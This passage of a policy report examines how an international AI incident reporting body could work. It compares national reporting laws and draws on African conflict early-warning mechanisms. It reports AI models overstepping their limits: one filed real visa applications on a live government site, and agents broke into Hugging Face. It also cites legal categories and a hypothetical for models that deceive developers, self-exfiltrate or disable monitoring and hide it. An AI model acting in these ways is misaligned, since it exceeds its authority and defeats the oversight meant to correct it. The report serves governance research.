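# Designing International AI Incident Reporting Bodies That States Will Let Work

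## What would an international AI incident reporting body do, and why study conflict early warning?

An artificial intelligence (AI) incident reporting body collects accounts of what has gone wrong with AI systems, analyses them and alerts others who may face the same problem. Several governments now oblige AI companies to report serious incidents, but no international organisation has the standing to gather those reports from states around the world, compare them and warn other states. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that as of July 2025 international institutions had called for AI incident reporting but none had put it into practice. The closest was the AI Incidents Monitor, launched in 2023 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The monitor draws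 its cases from the news media, so it misses incidents that journalists don't cover.

Governments moved closer to the idea in the autumn of 2026. In September, leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission asked for shared reporting of serious safety incidents in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They also asked United Nations members to explore creating an international institution for frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a trial of incident reporting among interested countries, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies then signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government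 of the Netherlands published in November. The signatories only recognised the value of exploring whether an international mechanism would help. The United States and China, whose companies build most of the strongest models, were not among the original signatories of the September call, and neither signed the Paris declaration.

### Incidents, near misses and capability reports

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system caused harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that the OECD counts: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of legally protected rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. One such incident occurred in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) belonging to the American company OpenAI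 broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that occurred while Anthropic, another American developer, was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

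A capability report describes what an AI system can do, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, a developer might find in testing that an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help, and tell its government. Other governments would want to know too, even though nobody had been harmed or narrowly escaped harm. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but the declaration does not oblige any government to share that information with other countries. The institution that the September signatories had in mind would also need capability reports, since it was to convene states when a model crossed a capability threshold.

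Definitions differ on near misses. The OECD counts them as "AI hazards", which also include risks that could plausibly lead to an incident, while Wei and Heim use "incident" for both harmful events and near misses. Legal definitions tend to be narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared several and found that the European Union's AI Act mainly covers harm that has already happened. California's law covers some events before any harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to escape control. Two countries' incident counts may therefore measure different things, and an episode like the visa applications can fall outside a legal duty to report. Wong wrote in October that near misses may not trigger existing requirements, although other countries could learn from them. His proposed pilot would start with agreement on common incident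 categories.

### The path of a report

With an international body in place, a report would travel in three steps:

1. From company to state. The company that built or runs the AI system tells a government what happened.
2. From state to international body. The government passes the report on, normally through one designated office, the national focal point.
3. From body to other states. The body's permanent staff, its secretariat, analyse the report and warn governments that may face the same problem.

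A state influences the first step mainly through its laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists eight jurisdictions with no duty to report serious incidents that general-purpose AI causes. The eight include Canada, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, which all signed the September call for shared reporting. A company can still report voluntarily where no law requires it, as Anthropic did over the visa forms.

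A government can withhold an incident report from the international body. It may have good reasons, such as an unrepaired security hole or an ongoing criminal investigation, or it may want to avoid embarrassment or protect a successful national company. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD's framework, which has 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, so that reports from different countries can be compared. But the framework does not override national laws on privacy, intellectual property and security, and each country decides for itself how to respond. Whatever its motive, a government could classify a report as a security matter and send nothing while still following the framework.

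Anthropic disclosed the visa episode to the public. If it had told only the US government, other governments whose online forms were open to the same mistake would have depended on American officials to tell them.

A state can also stop a report after the international body has received it. Member states write the body's rules and can include a veto, for example by forbidding the secretariat to circulate anything about a country without that country's consent, or by requiring every member to agree before an alert goes out. Even without a formal veto, a government can object in private, and a secretariat that relies on that government's reports and payments has a strong incentive to comply.

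If a government does not report an incident, the body can use open sources, meaning information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as news reports. But a body with only open sources would learn of an incident no sooner than the public. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

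An international body would help mainly by combining reports. In the twenty jurisdictions covered by the *Mapping* study, every reporting duty requires a single actor to report on what it controls, and no law or policy creates a body to combine those reports. If the same fault appeared in three companies' models in three countries, each authority might see only one minor case.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a method for deciding which cases need attention beyond one country. They wrote eight criteria, including severity, cross-border spread and shared causes, and applied them to ten cases. By these criteria, five cases needed international coordination, two needed an alert or other support, and three needed no international response. One of the two alerts concerned a database on a platform for AI agents, whose exposure had done little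 damage but could have done a great deal. Sexual deepfakes of real people, made without their consent, qualified for international coordination only when the researchers assessed them together, because a single image fell below the threshold. The exercise is fair evidence that such sorting is possible, but weaker evidence of how it would work in practice, because the researchers chose the cases themselves and worked from documented events, with no government withholding information.

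### Conflict early warning

The Paris signatories also committed to "early warning systems". Regional organisations of states have run systems under that name for decades to help prevent conflict. In that field, early warning means collecting and analysing signs of coming violence and alerting those able to act.

Conflict early warning has four steps: collect, analyse, warn and respond. In a dispute over grazing land near a border, for example, local monitors might report a run of cattle thefts and rumours of herders buying guns. Analysts compare these reports with those from earlier seasons and judge whether fighting is likely. If they think it is, they warn officials on both sides of the border. Somebody then has to respond, by sending mediators or police, or by opening another water point for the herds. Even if the analysts do their part perfectly, the minister who receives the warning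 may do nothing. Specialists call this failure to act on a warning in time the warning-response gap.

Four organisations supply most of the experience that follows:

- The Intergovernmental Authority on Development (IGAD) has seven member states in and around the Horn of Africa. Its Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanism (CEWARN) dates from 2002 and began with violence between herding communities across borders.
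- The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) began in 1975 as a project of economic integration and later took on peace and security. Its early-warning network, ECOWARN, has its legal basis in a protocol of 1999.
- The African Union (AU) is the organisation of the whole continent and replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002. Its Continental Early Warning System serves the Peace and Security Council, the fifteen-member body that decides how the AU responds to conflicts.
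- The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) grew out of Cold War talks between East and West and spans Europe, Central Asia and North America. In 1992 it created the post of High Commissioner on National Minorities, whose holder tries to spot and calm ethnic tensions before they turn violent.

CEWARN's mandate shows where the authority of such a mechanism can end. As IGAD describes it, CEWARN receives and shares information about potentially violent conflicts, analyses it, develops scenarios and formulates options for response. The mandate does not include the power to carry out those options, which remains with governments.

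### Why the comparison is useful, and what it leaves out

A regional early warning mechanism reports on the same governments that control the organisation running it. They sit on the organisation's governing councils, owe it money and supply much of its information. CEWARN, for instance, collects data through national networks and civil society groups inside member states, so it needs the cooperation of governments it may have to embarrass.

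An international AI incident reporting body would be in much the same position as a conflict early warning system. The countries with the most to report would be those whose companies build the strongest models, and the body would depend most on those same countries for money and cooperation. Diplomats designing it can study how governments in Africa and Europe responded to conflict warnings about themselves, which is better evidence than what governments promise at a summit.

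Conflict early warning is a good guide to how governments treat an organisation that reports on them, but it is of little use for the technical work of investigating an AI failure. Monitors can watch a road or a market for signs of violence, whereas present knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, as Wong pointed out. Conflicts also build up in particular places, while a flawed model can be in use in every member state at once.

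Four pressures on the regional mechanisms matter most for an AI body. The first is sovereignty, a state's claim to final authority within its own borders, which a government can invoke to refuse monitors, reject a finding or keep a matter off the agenda. The second is withheld information, when a government or company does not share facts the body needs, or shares them late or only in part. The third is politicised reporting, when governments or officials write, time or suppress reports to help a friend or damage a rival. The fourth is dependence on donors, when outsiders such as foreign governments and foundations pay for much of the body's work. This gives them influence over the body and leaves it exposed if they stop paying. More than twenty years after CEWARN began, IGAD still lists sustainable funding among the mechanism's goals.

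## Who has to report AI incidents today, and what reaches other countries?

According to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union had adopted duties to report incidents involving general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California's duty has since taken effect, New York's begins on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's begins a year later. None of the laws in the table below requires the authority that receives a report to warn a government outside its jurisdiction.

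| Duty | Who reports, and what | To whom | Deadline | Can the recipient share it abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (in force) | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Confidential details only under a confidentiality arrangement |
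| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems: serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | As for Article 55 |
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The law lists only Californian and US federal recipients |
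| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | "Other governmental entities"; no mention of foreign ones |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Providers of public services: illegal content and illegal use | The competent authorities | No fixed number of hours or days | No provision |
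| China, cybersecurity incident measures (2025) | Network operators: larger cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace regulators, police or sector regulators | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | No provision |

### The European Union

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act contains two reporting duties, but only the one in Article 55 has much effect today. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Under the text quoted by the law firm act legal in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the provider (the company that puts the model on the market) must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission.

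The definition of a serious incident that DLA Piper (2025) reproduces covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It normally excludes near misses. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) judge that the July attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

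Article 55 sets no deadlines in days. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets them for companies that sign it. A signatory has two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harms. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The five-day category includes the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and a model copying itself out of its developer's control. A company that doesn't sign the code, as Meta chose not to in 2025, must still report under Article 55 but has no fixed timetable.

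The second duty, in the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, covers high-risk AI systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Their providers report to national market surveillance authorities, the offices that police product safety, which must then notify the Commission. The reporting deadlines in the table come from Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier the EU brought in the Digital Omnibus on AI. This amending regulation extended the deadlines for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses, with other high-risk systems following in 2028. Article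 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it has little effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

Article 55 has already led to incident reporting. The AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI filed the first serious incident report of the enforcement period in September, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Next Web classed the episode as a misalignment incident, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and said it caused no damage. OpenAI may therefore have reported more than the legal definition required.

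The Commission still lacks complete information about incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for further details, including how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed in response. The request for a number suggests that the reports so far had not given officials a reliable count. An open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises makes the related complaint that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, and argues that the EU needs the capacity to check.

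European officials can question these American companies directly because the AI Act binds any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever it is based. Companies want access to that large market, so the EU can question them without an agreement between governments. A small country can impose the same duty by law, but a developer that would lose little by leaving has less reason to comply.

Regulators outside the EU can receive some of what the AI Office learns. Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with them where necessary, but only under a bilateral or multilateral arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Without one, the Commission can still publish a general warning, but it cannot send a foreign regulator the confidential details that would help the regulator find the same fault in its own country.

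### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal duty to report AI incidents in general, and three of its states have stepped in. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury;
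- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

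Only the last item covers events that have not yet caused harm, so if someone stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would ordinarily not have to report the theft to California.

The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal where members of the public can also file reports. Large developers also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

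Under the law, the office or the state's Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The law does not list foreign governments or international organisations as recipients. The reporting section, reproduced by the legal research service CounselStack, also exempts reports from California's public-records law, so a journalist or a foreign regulator cannot obtain one by request.

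Other countries will probably see only an annual summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain anonymised, aggregated information and must omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A foreign regulator could learn from it that incidents had occurred, but might not learn which model to check.

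New York copied much of California's law and shortened the deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

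The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is less strict than California's law about sharing reports. The new office may pass them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, weighing factors such as severity, continuing risk and the need to coordinate, and shared reports stay exempt from public disclosure. A lawyer could argue that a foreign ministry or regulator is a governmental entity, but no one has tested that reading because the law is not yet in force. A New York official might be free to send one urgent report to London, but a standing exchange would need the consent of Congress, because the US Constitution bars a state from making an agreement with a foreign power without it.

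Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance*). Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The reporting duty starts in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

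Congress could replace all three. A bipartisan House draft would suspend state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A Senate draft from September would override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A federal reporting duty might benefit other countries, because reports would go to the only level of American government that can make treaties. Other countries would lose if Congress removed the state duties without a comparable replacement.

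State laws already let California and New York designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent reporting standards, which a developer can then choose to follow instead of the state's rules. New York will still require copies of the reports, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. California's law has no such condition, so its emergency office could stop receiving some reports.

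### China

China treats AI incidents mainly as matters of illegal content and network security. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers that discover illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the relevant authorities. Providers must also report users who use the service for illegal activity. The measures set no deadline in hours or days. These rules can cover illegal content that injures nobody, but they don't clearly cover a model that deceives its developer.

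A second set of rules, on reporting cybersecurity incidents, took effect in November 2025. It covers network operators, including AI companies, when an incident that meets a set severity threshold damages their systems or data. Operators of critical infrastructure must report within one hour and most other companies within four, the shortest deadlines in the table. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese company's servers, the company might have to report it within hours, but as a security breach, and the report would not have to explain how the model came to do it.

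Neither set of rules provides for sending reports to other governments. China's Data Security Law also prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. A foreign authority investigating an incident would need the Chinese government's cooperation, and so would an international reporting body.

### What international organisations may collect

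The OECD offers the most developed tools, including a voluntary reporting framework designed by Perset and colleagues. The framework is spreading. The European Commission says it seeks to align its approach to Article 73 with the framework and with the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. Even if every national template matched the framework, someone would still have to send the reports abroad.

The monitor works from published news, so it needs no government's permission to record an incident. But it cannot require a company or ministry to confirm or correct a story, or to explain what caused the incident.

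Governments also cooperate through their AI safety institutes, public teams that test advanced models. The institutes formed an international network in November 2024 with ten founding members, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China. It has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare testing methods and run joint exercises. An institute may know a great deal about an unreleased model, but it usually gets access through an agreement with the developer and has to keep the developer's secrets. The network was not set up as a channel for incident reports and cannot compel its members to share any.

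The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military matters. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who write assessments that synthesise existing research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments and others, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel may cite published incidents as evidence, and governments may describe incidents at the dialogue, but neither body can require anyone to report an incident or respond to an alert.

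The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) works nationally but often influences practice abroad. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed it to work with industry to add AI to the standards and frameworks that incident-response teams use. NIST writes guidance and does not regulate, so it cannot require companies to report incidents to it. Its guidance could still gain legal force through California and New York, whose laws let officials designate a federal "guidance document" as an accepted way to comply. A NIST document would qualify only if its reporting standards were at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

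### Why companies seldom report voluntarily

Voluntary reports could fill some of these gaps. The hope was that companies and governments would contribute their own records to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms from AI that Sean McGregor began building in late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) acknowledges that this has not happened and attributes companies' failure to contribute largely to liability.

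Under tort law, an injured person can sue for damages but has to establish a harm. An incident report records a harm and, if it is done well, its cause. In American lawsuits, a process called discovery lets each side obtain the other's relevant documents, so an engineer's honest account of why a product hurt someone could become the best evidence against the engineer's employer. Reports that are more useful for preventing a repeat may therefore cost the company more in court.

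McGregor thinks this danger is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about two thousand similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Courts are extending product liability to software, and AI companies already face such suits. Many companies still collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These records help engineers without labeling anything as "harm", but outsiders rarely see them.

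McGregor's note draws on long experience of running the database and advising companies and governments, not on a survey of companies, so it cannot show how much of companies' silence is due to liability. Embarrassment, trade secrets and the effort of writing reports may also matter. Some companies do disclose incidents, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. But in the Hugging Face attack, the visa applications and the German wiki case, the model had acted on somebody else's system, where an outsider might have found the traces. Those disclosures are weak evidence that a company would report an incident nobody else could discover.

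Current laws only partly solve the problem. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing. California exempts the state's copy from public-records requests. Neither measure stops an American plaintiff from seeking the company's own files, which usually contain more than the report it sent to the regulator.

Governments find it easier to collect security data than harm data. They have shared lists of software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally accept that this helps everyone. A register of injuries that plaintiffs could use against powerful companies would meet far more resistance. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with AI security incidents and widen the scope later. This is politically sensible, but a reporting body that stopped at security would miss cases such as a chatbot that encourages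 a teenager's suicide. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define a broad range of incident terms and open a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports.

Databases that draw on news reports cannot fill the gap when companies do not disclose incidents. If a model disables its monitoring software during internal use and an engineer catches it, there is no victim or lawsuit for the press to cover. A theft of model weights that the developer discovers and keeps quiet would not reach these databases either. A country that relied on them would know a good deal about deepfakes and chatbots but very little about failures inside the laboratories that build the strongest models.

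### Between a national report and an international warning

Suppose a developer in San Francisco finds that one of its unreleased models has repeatedly disabled its monitoring and hidden that it did so. If this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer must tell California officials within 15 days. They may tell the federal government, which may tell US allies, but neither has to. The developer may not owe the EU's AI Office a serious incident report, because nobody has been harmed. A laboratory in Paris or Beijing that is about to train a model in the same way would not find out unless the developer or an official chose to share the information.

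Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has warned that incidents are often international and likely to recur, Uuk reports, and Canada has proposed an international board for AI. For a report like the one from San Francisco to become an international warning, governments would need to supply four things that do not exist today:

1. A legal route out of the country. National laws would have to require the receiving authority to forward certain reports abroad, or at least state plainly that it may.
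2. An organisation to receive them. It would need a mandate to hold confidential reports from any participating state, and rules on secrecy that governments and companies trust.
3. A common threshold. The same event would have to count in Sacramento, Brussels and Beijing, including near misses and failures that never leave a laboratory.
4. Analysts with authority to warn. They would have to compare reports from different countries and alert the states at risk, even when the government that sent a report would prefer them to wait.

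## How were the regional early-warning mechanisms built?

African governments have already had to decide which events count, where reports go, who may read them and who may raise an alarm, questions that are still open in AI reporting. Between 1999 and 2002, IGAD, ECOWAS and the African Union each answered them in a protocol, a binding agreement that supplements an organisation's founding treaty. In each case, member states let the regional organisation watch for violence on their territory in return for keeping control of a later step.

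### CEWARN: starting with cattle raids

IGAD's predecessor was a drought agency that six countries founded in 1986. When members relaunched it as IGAD ten years later, they added peace and security to its work. Meeting in Khartoum in 2000, they decided to create an early-warning mechanism. IGAD's *CEWARN Strategy Framework* (2020) dates the protocol that established the mechanism to a 2002 summit, also in Khartoum.

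Kasujja, in *Expectations and Reality in Conflict Prevention*, describes how the mechanism worked in its first years. It had five layers:

- Field monitors collected information in the border districts. Fourteen worked from mid-2003 in the Karamoja Cluster, where Ethiopia, Kenya, Uganda and what is now South Sudan meet. Eight more started in June 2005 where Kenya, Ethiopia and Somalia meet.
- A national research institute in each country, under contract to CEWARN, employed a country coordinator who supervised the monitors and analysed their reports.
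- A national unit inside a government ministry received the analysis and organised the response. The government chose the unit's head.
- The CEWARN Unit in Addis Ababa checked quality, compared countries and proposed responses.
- Two committees of officials oversaw the whole. The heads of the national units met twice a year as a technical committee. They made recommendations to a Committee of Permanent Secretaries, senior officials who set policy and answered to the member states' ministers.

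The national unit was a national focal point that had to act on the information as well as pass it on.

Suppose that in 2005 raiders from Uganda drove off a herd on the Kenyan side of the border. A report of the raid would have travelled like this:

1. A field monitor in the Kenyan district filled in a standard incident report. The most important entries were the number of people killed and the number of animals lost.
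2. The country coordinator at Kenya's research institute received the form and entered it in the CEWARN Reporter, a program that a Boston company had written for the mechanism.
3. The coordinator used the program to compare the raid with earlier ones and look for a trend, then wrote an alert or a longer analysis. The unit in Addis Ababa checked the work.
4. The national units in Kenya and Uganda received the alert. CEWARN sent alerts immediately, while its fuller reports on each country and each border cluster came out every three months.
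5. The national units contacted police, local officials, elders and peace committees, who tried to recover the animals or head off a revenge raid. CEWARN later set up a Rapid Response Fund to pay for such efforts.
6. The technical committee discussed the reports at its next meeting and sent its recommendations to the permanent secretaries.

Monitors also filed a weekly situation report on topics such as relations between communities, trade, natural disasters and local security. They filed it even when nothing had gone wrong, so analysts knew what a normal month looked like and could notice changes. Capability reports on AI would serve a similar purpose.

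In Rural 21's *Anticipate and prevent violent conflicts* (2012), a CEWARN officer describes a raid, based on a real one, that ended with the livestock recovered and a handover ceremony combining state law with local customs of reconciliation. The two countries also agreed on a version of events, despite poor communication in the area. This is a success story from the mechanism's own staff, so it doesn't show how often such efforts succeeded. It does explain why a government might want a shared record, since each side would otherwise have had only its own herders' account.

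An annex to the protocol allows CEWARN to gather information on smuggling, refugees, land mines and banditry as well as livestock theft and disputes over grazing and water, but member states chose to start with cross-border violence among pastoralists, people who live by herding. Kasujja gives several reasons. Every member had an interest in the problem, because dry rangelands run along all the region's borders, with similar ethnic groups on both sides. Governments were willing to share information about it and expected this to calm existing conflicts without fuelling new ones. They also hoped to build enough confidence to take on other kinds of conflict later.

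Raiding had also become harder for any one government to control. ReliefWeb's *Conflict Early Warning in the Horn*, which reproduces the introduction to IGAD's own history of the mechanism, attributes this to the spread of automatic weapons and the retreat of state authority from the rangelands. Governments had previously treated herders' conflicts as a low priority for each country to manage alone. But police chasing raiders have to stop at the border, and by the late 1990s raids were frequent enough that governments wanted a regional approach.

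Ibrahim Farah, writing for the peacebuilding organisation Conciliation Resources, concludes that regional politics kept CEWARN away from wars between its members and from their significant civil wars. Governments in the Horn were supporting rebel groups in neighbouring countries, as Kasujja notes, so tracking rebels would have meant accusing member governments. Ethiopia and Eritrea also disputed their border. CEWARN dealt with local, low-level violence until 2012, when IGAD widened its scope.

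Sean McGregor advises beginning AI reporting with security incidents for much the same reason, that governments already want each other's help there. IGAD credits the pastoral pilot with building trust among its members by solving practical problems. But starting with the pilot meant that the region's early-warning mechanism did not cover its deadliest conflicts for ten years.

Member states also kept a good deal of control over how CEWARN worked inside their borders. *CEWARN's Strategy Framework and Civil Society Partnership*, a study by the South African conflict-resolution organisation ACCORD based on twenty interviews, reports that the protocol provided for a committee around each national unit but did not require one. The committee was to include members from the police, the army, parliament, religious bodies and civil society, but some governments appointed only a head of unit. Officials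 were wary of a regional information-gathering system, and each country had to negotiate where in government its unit would sit. ACCORD cites a finding that only three countries had a working unit by 2013, ten years after CEWARN began operating.

The monitors took the greatest personal risk. Some of their neighbours accused them of "selling out", and people involved in the violence targeted them. CEWARN later replaced them with staff from established organisations, partly because it could not guarantee the monitors' safety and partly because of the expense. The monitors in the border clusters cost $600,000 a year, and IGAD could not afford to extend the network to whole countries.

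### ECOWARN: regional offices and a civil-society network

West African governments agreed to a mechanism with a much broader scope. During the 1990s they had already sent troops into civil wars in two member states, Liberia and Sierra Leone, through ECOMOG, the ECOWAS ceasefire force. A 1993 treaty revision called for a regional system to observe peace and security, and in December 1999 the heads of state created one through ECOWAS's *Protocol A/P.1/12/99*, which deals with conflict prevention, peacekeeping and security.

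The protocol covers internal conflicts that threaten to cause a humanitarian disaster or endanger regional peace, as well as massive human rights violations and the overthrow, or attempted overthrow, of an elected government. IGAD's members kept these subjects away from CEWARN. ECOWAS members probably went further because neighbours' wars had already sent armed groups and refugees across their borders, and they were already paying for the response.

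Article 23 sets up an Observation and Monitoring Centre at the secretariat in Abuja, Nigeria, to collect and analyse data and write reports. Article 24 divides the member states into four zones. An office in Banjul covered Cape Verde, The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Mauritania and Senegal, and one in Monrovia covered Ghana, Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Offices in Ouagadougou and Cotonou covered the other seven states. Each office had to collect data every day on every state in its zone, process it and send a report to Abuja.

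The zonal offices answered to the Executive Secretary, who headed the ECOWAS secretariat (the post is now President of the ECOWAS Commission). Member states promised to guarantee the offices' freedom to operate and to give them legal immunities. Formally, the Liberian government therefore had no authority over what the Monrovia office wrote about Liberia, although the office had to maintain working relations with it. CEWARN had no equivalent, since it worked in each country through a unit inside a ministry.

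The zonal offices also needed sources outside the capitals, so ECOWAS turned to the West Africa Network for Peacebuilding (WANEP), a network of civil-society organisations founded in 1998. Kasujja's chart of the system shows a WANEP coordinator attached to each zone and a WANEP liaison officer at the centre in Abuja. The system used 93 indicators covering social, economic, military, cultural and humanitarian conditions, and monitored trends such as smuggling, the spread of small arms and the growth of militias and rebel groups. WANEP helped gather the evidence, but civil society had no formal place in the bodies that decided how to respond.

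A report from the centre could lead to action by two routes. The slower one ran through the Defence and Security Commission, made up of armed forces chiefs, officials in charge of internal security and foreign ministry experts. The commission examined the centre's reports and made recommendations to the Mediation and Security Council, nine member states that could authorise anything from mediation to a military mission. The commission met every quarter, so its recommendations could easily come too late if violence was weeks away.

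The faster route was through the Executive Secretary, who could send fact-finding and mediation missions based on his or her own assessment. The Executive Secretary could also activate the whole mechanism without a government's request, but then had to inform the members of the Council and consult the head of state who chaired ECOWAS before taking urgent measures. Sending troops still required the Council's approval.

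No single state could veto a Council decision. Six of the nine members had to be present for the Council to meet, and two-thirds of those present had to agree, so four votes could be enough. In exchange for a broad remit and regional offices on their soil, governments gave up individual control of the response but kept collective control. Their own military chiefs examined the centre's reports before recommendations reached the Council.

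### The African Union's Continental Early Warning System

The Organisation of African Unity held firmly to the principle that states should not interfere in each other's affairs. Engel (2022), in *The African Union's Early Warning System*, describes the African Union as moving from "non-interference" to "non-indifference". He has advised the AU's peace and security department since 2006, so his paper is unusually well informed but gives an insider's view.

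Article 12 of the African Union's *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council*, which heads of state adopted in July 2002, creates a Continental Early Warning System (CEWS). The system consists of a monitoring centre at the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa, known as the Situation Room, and the monitoring units of regional organisations such as IGAD and ECOWAS. These units must collect and process data at their own level and send it to the Situation Room.

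Article 12 also requires an analytical method based on "clearly defined and accepted" political, economic, social, military and humanitarian indicators. Because the indicators had to be accepted, governments had a say in what the system measured, and agreement took years. The AU held a first workshop with member states in October 2003 and drafted a plan in March 2005. At Kempton Park in South Africa in December 2006, government experts settled the outline of the indicators and decided that the system would use only open sources. Ministers endorsed the result in January 2007, and staff then wrote a handbook. According to Engel, the system became fully operational only in the early 2010s, about a decade after the protocol.

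Part of the delay was technical, because nobody had a ready-made system to copy. AU staff had to set up their own servers, fill a database and write procedures. They also developed several tools:

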